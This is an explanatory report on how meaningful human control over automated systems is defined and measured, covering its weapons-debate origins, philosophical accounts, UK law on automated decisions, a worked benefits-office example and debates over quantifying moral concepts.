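# Measuring meaningful human control and other abstract values

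## What meaningful human control is and why people want to measure it

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not only machines, actually direct what an automated system does and answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Engineers, doctors, regulators and philosophers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, diagnostic software and decisions about who gets a job or a benefit. Most of them agree that such control is worth having, but they agree much less on how to tell whether it exists. If nobody can check, it is easy to claim that a system meets the requirement when it doesn't.

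### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons, starts from this mismatch. The group pointed out that a human sets some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control rules out nothing. It asked instead for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission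 and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Three years later, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) derived the demand for such control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Some higher level of control is therefore needed, and the group used "meaningful" to name that threshold. It acknowledged that the word leaves open where the threshold lies, as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would.

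The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By 2014, meaningful human control was a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*), but many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shortened phrase could refer to control over whole weapon systems, their critical functions (such as selecting a target) or single attacks.

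The United States avoided the word "control". Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation's explanation that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement, by reflexively approving each strike it recommends. Article 36 took much the same view of the operator who only presses a button, but it concluded that such a person lacks real control, whereas the Americans concluded that control is the wrong thing to require.

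Outside the military, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, found the concept already in use for automated vehicles, truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. The problem of control differs between fields. In a partly automated car, the driver gives up some of the driving. Calvert (2025) observes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that in hospitals a clinician is nearly always in charge of the machine, and the harder question is who decides and on whose advice. Many authors who use the phrase do not define it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 health-related texts in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* and coded 168 passages that mention it, of which 124 gave no purpose for the control.

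A similar phrase now has legal force in administrative decisions. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When such a decision is a significant one about a person, the organisation must inform them, hear their representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The section came fully into force in February 2026, and it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. For the intelligence services, the same section sets a far weaker test, which a process passes if it includes an *opportunity* for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an official who could object but never does would satisfy it. Under the general rule, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment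 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, meaningful involvement depends on whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

### The responsibility gap

The worry behind meaningful human control is older than the phrase. Matthias named it in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that to have control they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the device will do. Whoever switches the device on accepts the consequences, but the maker is responsible if it doesn't behave as the manual describes.

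This arrangement fails when machines keep learning after delivery. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover was steering by data it had gathered after landing. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour raises the same difficulty. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

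He granted that harm can already occur without anyone being to blame. If a technician loses an ordinary remote-controlled rover in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and the public bears the cost. But a machine that learns by trial and error will make errors in normal operation, so such cases will no longer be rare accidents.

The obvious remedy is to have a person check the machine's output. Matthias dismissed this for software that diagnoses lung cancer, because hospitals would use the software where no pathologist is available, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. This seems too quick, since many organisations buy such software to save time or money while they still employ experts. The problem there is that the experts may lack the time, information or standing to do more than agree with the machine.

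A later study of crisis-management technology, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), divides the gap into four kinds: nobody is to blame, nobody can explain the outcome morally, nobody can explain it to the public, or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The last is closest to control because it exists before anything has gone wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly defines closing the "control gap" as building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, and treats finding someone to blame as secondary.

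### Neighbouring ideas

A human *in the loop* is a person without whom a process cannot continue. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate. Suppose an official in a benefits office must sign every refusal that the software drafts, and she signs them all. The process stops without her signature, so she is in the loop on any definition, but her judgement has no effect on what happens to the applicants.

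A human *on the loop* can stop or redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself, like someone watching a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. How much control this gives depends on how much time the person has to intervene. Baum and Laux note that an automated car's emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct it, so the driver is not meaningfully supervising it.

*Human oversight*, as Baum and Laux define it, also requires the overseer to be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where this would substantially reduce its risks. They argue that a well-prepared overseer, of the kind the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, may protect people better than having a person sign off on every decision. Oversight in this sense still needs somebody to watch the running system, whereas meaningful human control may not.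 *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. The vehicle may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it separate lanes that pedestrians and cyclists do not use.

*Legal liability* can attach to people who controlled very little. Some of its forms, such as strict liability, require only a simple causal link. Suppose military rules make a commander answerable for a weapon whose limits nobody has explained to her. Making her liable does not bring the weapon under any more control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write and change software, describes the same problem in office work, where people take the blame for an incident although they lacked the authority to halt the action, access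 to the system's state, the tools to change it or the time to step in. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which the human nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, set out to develop the theory that the slogan "meaningful human control" lacked. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on when people are responsible for their actions. On that view, a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons, unlike that of someone acting from a phobia. It must also be the person's own, a requirement that someone who has been brainwashed doesn't meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to the people and machine together, which they treat as one decision-making system.

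*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts had been different, the behaviour would have been different too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

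The condition requires the same person to understand a weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups have all the necessary understanding, and nobody intends any harm, but no individual meets the condition.

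The account also gives a way out of Matthias's dilemma. He took control to require that somebody could predict the particular behaviour. On this account, a learning system may be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right things reliably enough for its purpose, and the people whose reasons it tracks may be as far away as its designers or the legislature. Someone therefore has to decide whose reasons count and which ones, a moral question that engineers can't settle by testing the machine. Control also doesn't guarantee decent conduct. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, both conditions hold, and that is why she is culpable. Researchers have since tried to turn the two conditions into tests.

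### What a measure would be for

Designers want to know which of two arrangements leaves people with more control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving study, compares a car that the driver and automation steer together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel, with one that they take turns steering.

Regulators want to know whether organisations comply, and have reason to doubt that they do. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate their recruitment are probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that employers do not realise they are doing so. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence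 that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

After an accident, investigators want to know whether anyone had control at the time. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as sky. Whether it is fair to hold the driver or the manufacturer responsible depends on what each knew about such errors and could have done about them.

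These uses require different kinds of measurement. Comparing designs requires a scale, and checking compliance requires a threshold. An accident inquiry needs a finding about particular people at a particular moment, and an average over a thousand trips is little help in determining whether one driver had time to brake.

Whatever the use, somebody has to decide what to look for. The definitions differ in wording, but five components keep coming back.

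| Component | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Someone understands the system's abilities and limits and the situation it works in | The information requirement of Article 36; the first half of tracing |
| Ability and authority to intervene | Someone has the time, the means and the standing to change or stop what is happening | The "timely intervention" of Article 36; the rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that responsibility should match ability and authority |
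| Influence on the outcome | What the person does makes a difference to what happens | The "real influence" in the guidance of the ICO |
| Responsiveness to reasons | The system would behave differently if the relevant reasons or facts were different | Tracking |
| An answerable person | Someone can see that others may fairly hold them to account | The accountability requirement of Article 36; the second half of tracing |

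Neither of the two main accounts supports scoring each component and adding up the results. Article 36 holds that each of its elements has its own test of sufficiency, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracking and tracing as separately necessary, so strength in one component cannot make up for a lack in another. The official in the benefits office may know the software well, have full authority to refuse its drafts, and have her name on every letter. Her average score across the five components would be respectable, but her approval would still be a rubber stamp under the ICO's guidance.

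## The steps from a value to a measurement

A designer building for "control" or "animal welfare" needs to know what to make, and an inspector judging the result needs to know what to look at. Philosophers of technology have mostly worked on the designer's problem, and social scientists on the inspector's. The two problems are easy to confuse because both start from a value and can end in a number.

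### From a value to design requirements

The best-known tool for designers is the *values hierarchy* of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. The top level contains values such as privacy or safety. The middle level contains norms, which define what it means to respect a value in a given setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build to. Moving down the levels is called *specification*.

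The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports one of his examples from a lecture, housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and the two norms that follow from it are that hens should have laying nests and enough living space. "Enough living space" then becomes at least 450 cm² of floor per hen (less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4) and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. These figures date from the period of the conventional battery cage. Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021) says that a 1999 EU directive banned those cages but still allowed "enriched" ones.

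Each item in the hierarchy exists *for the sake of* the one above it. Floor area exists for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, list four relations that the phrase covers. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle. Suppose software in a benefits office makes recommendations and a caseworker decides. A button for rejecting a recommendation is a means to human control, while abolishing a quota of 60 decisions a day removes an obstacle to it. Asking "for the sake of what?" about a finished design can also reveal values that nobody wrote down.

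None of these links is a deduction, so someone can accept the value of animal welfare and still reject the figure of 450 cm². Van de Poel therefore sets two criteria for the step from value to norm. Following the norm must be an appropriate response to the value and a sufficient one. Providing nests is appropriate but insufficient, since a hen with a nest may still have no room to turn round. The step from norm to requirement then adds detail about when the norm applies, what to aim for and what to do. In lecture slides that share the chapter's title, *Design for values*, van de Poel reduces adequacy to whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value.

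Measuring a value requires knowing what the value is. The Delft Design for Values Institute says the usual picture of the hierarchy leaves out this level, called *conceptualisation*, although van de Poel spent much of the lecture on it. He uses a health app to show how the design depends on what privacy is taken to mean. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control over one's information, users need a way to decide who sees what and to change their minds. On a third conception, data should flow only where the norms of the setting allow, for instance to a doctor but not to an employer, and the designers have to build those norms into the app.

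Hen welfare has the same difficulty. One can define it by hens' needs in natural conditions or by how they feel, which researchers might gauge through stress. Savory, in *Laying hen welfare standards*, points out that farmers adopted battery cages to improve hens' health, and finds that the cages have more advantages than disadvantages. Savory says the public cares most about one of the Farm Animal Welfare Council's "Five Freedoms", the freedom to behave normally. People who disagree about cages may therefore agree on most of the facts but differ over which part of welfare matters most.

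### Meeting the requirements without measuring the value

Specification ends when the designer knows what to build. Operationalisation fixes what someone must observe, and what rule they must apply, to judge whether the value is present. An inspector can check the floor area, height and nests of an empty henhouse and find that it meets every requirement, without learning how hens fare in it.

In *Integration of animal welfare into housing systems for laying hens*, Blokhuis and Metz (1992) first identified parameters for welfare and then, separately, set out requirements for housing. In *Welfare Quality® assessment protocol for laying hens*, Van Niekerk, Gunnink and van Reenen report an example of the inspector's task, an assessment of 122 farms with a score for each of several welfare criteria.

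The requirements for the benefits office might be a reject button, access to the applicant's file, a training course and no daily quota. As with the hen house, an auditor could check all four while the office is empty. Showing whether the caseworkers ever form a judgement of their own takes a different sort of evidence. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, gives an example. To find out whether teachers rely too much on AI, its evaluators would observe how often a teacher reviews AI-generated quizzes for the learning outcomes they should cover.

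If the specification is sufficient, meeting it is evidence that the value is present. But whether it is sufficient depends partly on what happens in use, and designers can get this wrong. For example, engineers developed more efficient light bulbs for the sake of sustainability. The bulbs met their requirement, but people responded by using more lamps in more places. For this reason van de Poel wants designers to test prototypes in proper use and to keep monitoring products after release. However, the values hierarchy doesn't provide an instrument for these tests.

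### Four levels, from concept to score

Political scientists faced this problem when they tried to measure democracy. Democracy is a *construct*, a property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguished four levels between a construct and a number, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to the evaluation of generative AI.

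The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, chosen from that range and tied to things people can observe. The *instrument* is whatever produces the measurements, such as a questionnaire, a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters. The *scores* are the results of applying the instrument to particular cases. Researchers can also return to earlier steps, for example to repair the instrument or rethink the definition after seeing an odd score.

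Each step involves choices. Wallach and colleagues illustrate them with text that demeans social groups. To systematise the concept, someone has to choose which groups to consider, which patterns of language qualify as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and how to combine the counts of those patterns. To operationalise it, someone has to choose who looks for the patterns and write their instructions. Sociolinguists know about language, members of the groups know what demeans them, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest. Before applying the instrument, researchers must decide which outputs to sample, and from what population. Afterwards they need evidence that the scores measure what they are meant to measure.

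In AI, the people who build the instrument usually make most of these choices. Wallach and colleagues want to open the first step to outsiders, who can argue with a definition far more easily than with a classifier. A disabled person who reads the list of demeaning patterns might notice that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but she would be unlikely to notice that gap in the classifier's code.

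Often nobody takes the first step explicitly. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give only broad definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and may have decided differently from one another. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models, more than half of which rested on a contested definition or none. Grouping contested definitions with missing ones seems a little harsh, since any definition of control will be contested, and a contested definition at least gives critics something to dispute.

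Several groups have tried to make the missing step easier or to involve more people in it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) involves members of the communities whose artefacts the images show. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) starts from what matters to the organisation that will use the system and to other stakeholders. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) reports two case studies in which using language models for some of the drafting made the step more feasible but also revealed the limitations of such help.

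*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on measurement in economics, cautions that although a model can produce many plausible scoring guides for one concept, each drawing the boundary slightly differently, choosing the one that answers the research question takes theory and knowledge of the setting. A moral concept also raises the question of who is entitled to choose, which a better model would not settle.

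Systematising a concept is close to what van de Poel calls conceptualising a value. After that step, the designer specifies requirements, while the inspector develops a measurement instrument.

### Two benefits offices

Imagine two benefits offices, North and South, where software reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it, and a caseworker makes the decision. A minister wants to know which office has more meaningful human control.

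The background concept of meaningful human control covers everything from a soldier's fire button to the wishes of a legislature. Liu and Xu call it more a philosophy of control than an actionable theory, which fairly describes a background concept. There are at least two defensible ways to narrow it.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees what the system does and can intervene. For the benefits office, this could mean that a decision is under control if the caseworker has examined the case and could have changed the outcome. The instrument is a random sample of 200 decided cases. A case counts as under control if the computer log shows that the caseworker opened the applicant's evidence before deciding, and if office rules let her depart from the recommendation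 without asking a manager. Opening a file is a *proxy*, or observable stand-in, for examining the case.

The other reading is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. In a benefits office, the people whose reasons count are arguably the legislators, and their reasons are the legal conditions for getting the benefit. A decision process is then under control to the extent that its results depend on the facts the law makes relevant, and on no others. The instrument is 100 pairs of fictional applications that testers send through the office's normal process. In 50 pairs, the only difference is that one applicant's savings are just above the legal limit and the other's are just below it, and the office passes if it decides the two applications differently. In the other 50, only the surname differs, and the office passes if it decides both applications the same way.

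Suppose that the developers of North's software wrote the legal conditions into it carefully, and that the caseworkers accept most recommendations without looking at the file. South has cruder software. Its caseworkers read nearly everything and correct many mistakes, but they disagree about what counts as savings, and some are more lenient than others. With invented but plausible figures, the results might look like this:

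| Level | Control as oversight by the caseworker | Control as responsiveness to the law's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human control |
| Systematised concept | The caseworker examined the case and could have changed the outcome | Outcomes change with the facts the law makes relevant, and with no others |
| Instrument | Logs and office rules for 200 decided cases | Decisions on 100 pairs of fictional applications |
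| Score for North | 60 of 200 (30%) | 94 of 100 (94%) |
| Score for South | 180 of 200 (90%) | 71 of 100 (71%) |

South has more control on the first reading and North on the second. Larger samples would not remove the disagreement, because it does not come from measurement error. Each instrument also has a case it scores badly. A caseworker who opens every file, glances at it and clicks "accept" would get full marks for oversight. An office that had dismissed all its caseworkers could get full marks for responsiveness, which is a problem for a measure of human control, even though legislators are also human.

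Which reading is better depends partly on the purpose of the measurement. Under the UK's test of meaningful human involvement, North would have cause to worry despite its 94%. Legislators who want to know whether their rules affect applicants would learn more from the fictional applications.

The minister may still want a single figure. If both scores carry equal weight, South leads 80.5 to 62. North overtakes it once responsiveness carries more than about 72% of the weight. Choosing the weights is part of defining control, and they can't be derived from the logs or the test applications.

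### Human agency and patient consent

Rankings also reverse in real measurements. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure how far AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately through action. It systematises this support as six behaviours: asking questions when a request lacks crucial information, respecting the user's own values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser.

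For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers filtered these down to 500. A second model scored each assistant's reply by deducting points from ten. In one test, a student asks for help working out why a statistic falls as she adds variables, but doesn't want to be told the answer. A reply loses seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored 0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment she could run, and scored 10.

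The team tested 25 models from five developers, and Anthropic's did best overall. Anthropic's models scored highest for leaving important decisions to the user, at 59.5%, but lowest for respecting the user's values, at 25.1%. xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0% on the same two behaviours. Someone who cares mainly about whether assistants steer people away from their values would therefore rank xAI above Anthropic.

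A larger gap lies between the definition and the instrument. Agency is a capacity of people, but the instrument scores single replies to invented users. A study of actual users might find that clarifying questions help them get what they want, or make them give up and go elsewhere. Sturgeon and colleagues treat the six behaviours as neither complete nor definitive, discourage reading the scores as an objective measure of agency, and call for randomised trials.

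*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for designers. Despite the paper's title, the method is mostly what this report calls specification. Engineers and other stakeholders turn values into goals and goals into tasks. Software then translates the tasks into "when this happens, then do that" rules, with deadlines and exceptions, and checks whether any rules conflict.

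A trial of the method used a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. The value was autonomy, with consent as its proxy, and the goal was to monitor only the vital signs that the patient had authorised. The checker found that if a patient cut back her consent while the system was tracking her outdoors, one rule forbade the tracking and another still required it. Two experts in requirements and the system's engineer met to resolve this conflict. The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose, so the group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

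The checker usefully found a clash that might otherwise have surfaced only when the system was in use with a patient. But anonymity protects privacy in the sense of secrecy, and the original goal was to protect autonomy. Under the revised rules, the sensors can keep running after a patient withdraws consent to outdoor tracking. Software that compares rules with one another cannot detect that the value behind them has changed. A patient might have noticed the change, but no patients took part in the meeting.

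## Whether a moral concept can be measured at all

The two benefits offices each received scores, but a sceptic may doubt that any such score measures something moral. Some doubts concern the word "meaningful", and others concern combining several kinds of evidence into one result.

### Value judgements inside the score

Calling control "meaningful" both describes an arrangement and expresses approval of it. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "right", which are supposed only to evaluate. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses Elizabeth Anderson's definition, under which a concept is thick if facts guide how people apply it, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and the things it covers belong together because of some human interest or value. Meaningful human control meets all three conditions. Inspectors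 look at logs and workloads to find out whether a caseworker has it. If she lacks it, the office has reason to change something. A caseworker reading a file has little in common with a driver holding a steering wheel, apart from our interest in having people direct machines and answer for them.

A sceptic can argue from this as follows:

1. Nobody can score a thick concept without first judging what is good, or good enough.
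2. An objective score does not depend on anybody's values.
3. So no score for meaningful human control is objective.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova rejects the second premise. She calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because someone has to decide whether well-being consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or functioning well. "Daily quotas reduce meaningful human control" would be mixed too.

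Ernest Nagel suggested in 1961 that scientists could avoid such decisions by estimating how far something fits a definition without endorsing the ideal behind it, as when a biologist reports that an animal is anaemic. Researchers would then assert only conditionals, such as "if control means having opened the file, then quotas reduce control". Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition, since communities disagree among themselves and nobody can study every definition. She also opposes leaving the choice to philosophers or legislators, because evaluative questions come up throughout a study and researchers learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they know what institutions do to orphans.

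Peters (2020) argues in *Values in science* that a finding conditional on an explicit definition holds whether or not the researcher endorses the values behind it, and that whoever settles the definition can ask the researchers what they have learned. This seems right, and it shows that such scores aren't just opinions. Whether caseworkers opened 60 of 200 files, for example, does not depend on anyone's politics. But readers tend to forget the condition. A minister who hears that North scores 30% for control is unlikely to remember what "control" meant in the study, and still has to act on some definition.

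Alexandrova therefore looks for faults in how researchers handle their value premises. She warns against *inattention*, where researchers don't notice their own value judgements, and *imposition*, where they build in a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. If economists measure national well-being only by the balance of positive over negative emotions, citizens may object that they also care about trust or justice.

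She proposes three rules. Researchers should state their value premises, check whether the finding holds on rival premises, and, if it doesn't, put the choice of premises to a public deliberation that includes those affected. The second rule is sometimes enough, because if quotas reduce control on every serious reading, nobody has to choose between readings. But the ranking of the two benefits offices depends on the reading, and so does the effect of income on well-being. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

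Alexandrova and Fabian tried such a deliberation with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know what "thriving" means for people in financial hardship. They first surveyed the charity's users and received 1,550 responses. A working group then brought together people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, the charity's staff and academics. Members conducted 23 interviews with people from groups other than their own, and the academics drew out themes for everyone to debate. Twelve more people with experience of hardship examined the resulting theory, as did the charity's users in a second survey. The group agreed on an account of thriving but had no validated scale when the paper appeared. Existing questionnaires had proved unsuitable, some because they were too onerous for a person desperate for money.

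Alexandrova and Fabian concede that such exercises can turn into box-ticking. It is easy to imagine a similar group for a benefits office, made up of applicants, caseworkers and managers. It is much harder for weapons, because the people with the most at stake will be near a future target, and nobody knows who they are.

### Disagreement without end

Deliberation may also fail to produce agreement. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that disputes about concepts such as art and democracy are genuine even though no argument can resolve them. He imagined a game like skittles in which each team has its own style of bowling. There are no points, judges or seasons. The team that plays best is the champion, and each team's supporters insist that theirs is the best. Everyone agrees that a bowler needs some speed, direction and spin, but they disagree about which matters most.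 Further matches can't settle the dispute, because it is partly about what counts as playing well.

An *essentially contested* concept, in Gallie's sense, credits someone with an achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently. New circumstances can unpredictably change what the achievement requires. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria. Meaningful human control seems to qualify. Article 36 ranks the deliberate human act first, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rank responsiveness to reasons above it. Machines that learn after delivery have changed what control might require.

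The sceptic then adds that a measure is correct only if it captures the correct use of the concept it measures. So if the concept of control has no correct use, no measure of it is correct.

Gallie considered the objection that the rival supporters in his example are confusing several concepts, such as fast bowling and straight bowling. He answered that the teams are playing the same game if they all developed their styles by imitating an *exemplar*, a past team or tradition that they all accept as showing how the game should be played. The exemplar of meaningful human control isn't obvious, but it might be a soldier who sees the target and pulls the trigger, or a doctor who examines the patient herself. If the parties share such an exemplar, it rules out some readings, such as any that would accept reflexive approval of whatever the computer recommends. If they don't, "meaningful human control"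 may be several concepts with one name, and each could have its own measure.

In both cases a measure can be correct relative to a stated reading. Someone who thinks that control consists in responsiveness to the law can still accept that North's caseworkers opened only 30% of the files. People can still dispute which reading the minister should use, and facts can bear on that dispute. If caseworkers make as many mistakes in the files they open as in the others, those who favour oversight need to explain why. *The Measurement Revolution?* argues similarly that in economics, having many possible measures of a concept does not make measurement subjective, so long as researchers check the measures against explicit criteria, which others may dispute.

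This reply doesn't help a court much, because a judge has to decide whether a particular refusal had meaningful human involvement. Somebody with authority must pick an interpretation, and those who prefer another will still have reason to object.

### When the measurement is the meaning

Such disputes would disappear if a concept meant whatever its instrument measured. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, came close to this view in 1927, when he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the idea partly to his laboratory, where he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out how to measure them. He also held that length measured with a ruler and length inferred from the travel time of light are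 strictly two concepts, which may share a name because the results agree where both methods apply.

Few philosophers defend operationalism now, but officials can adopt it without realizing it. Alexandrova reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An agency could likewise define a decision as having meaningful human involvement whenever the log shows that someone opened the file.

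But then no measure of control could be wrong, because a method that defines a concept is automatically valid, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out. The caseworker who only glances at each file would have full control by definition, and an auditor who objected would be misusing the word. If the agency added a minimum reading time, it would not improve its measure, only start measuring a different concept. The minister's question about which office has more control would also make no sense, because the two instruments would define separate concepts. Carl Hempel similarly objected that a new concept for every method in physics would multiply concepts endlessly and hinder a unified theory.

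Bridgman later admitted that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A more modest practice is still in use. The psychologist Edward Tolman defined hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Such a definition is provisional, and if a rat refuses food after a long fast, researchers have a reason to reconsider it.

Bridgman's warning against stretching concepts beyond the range of their measurements is also worth keeping. When a caseworker has 20 cases a day, opening the file may be a fair sign that she is exercising judgement. If she supervises software that decides 20,000, it is unclear what to measure instead, although people will go on using the word "control".

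### Adding up the components

An agency that has chosen an interpretation of meaningful human control, and doesn't confuse it with the instrument that measures it, may still want a single number. It might measure knowledge by a test mark, authority by a list of permitted actions, and influence by the share of outcomes that a person changed. These measures have no common unit, so anyone who adds them must decide how much each counts against the others, such as how much extra authority makes up for a lower test mark.

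Agreement on the weights would not be enough to make a scale quantitative. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, stresses that the distances on a quantitative scale must be comparable, as they are between degrees Celsius. The Rossi-Forel scale of earthquake intensity had ten levels, with signs such as "general panic", and nobody had reason to think that the steps between them were equal. Likewise, nobody has shown that increasing the share of files opened from 30% to 40% adds as much human control as increasing it from 80% to 90%.

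If the first files opened matter more than later ones, the agency might score oversight by the square root of the share opened. North's 0.30 becomes about 0.55, and South's 0.90 becomes about 0.95. North then overtakes South when responsiveness carries about 64% of the weight rather than 72%, even though no caseworker has done anything differently.

Ohnesorge also uses earthquakes to argue against involving affected people in devising quantitative measures. Intensity scales recorded shaking and damage at particular places, which residents cared about and helped to report. Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 assigned each earthquake a single number. Its successor, Keiiti Aki's moment scale, linked that number to the mechanism at the earthquake's source. This gave physicists a real quantity, but it was of little use for mapping local hazards, and seismologists have since revived intensity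 scales for that purpose. Ohnesorge concludes that successful quantification will often require scientists to set stakeholders' values aside.

One example is weak support for "frequently". The example also suggests that a measure can protect people without being quantitative in this strict sense, and inspectors of human control may not need a single number.

One option is a *profile*, which reports each component separately. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) recommends a similar approach for generative AI that reports distributions instead of single verdicts and makes the evaluators' assumptions visible. A profile avoids setting how much of one component makes up for less of another, but the minister still has to decide which office has more control.

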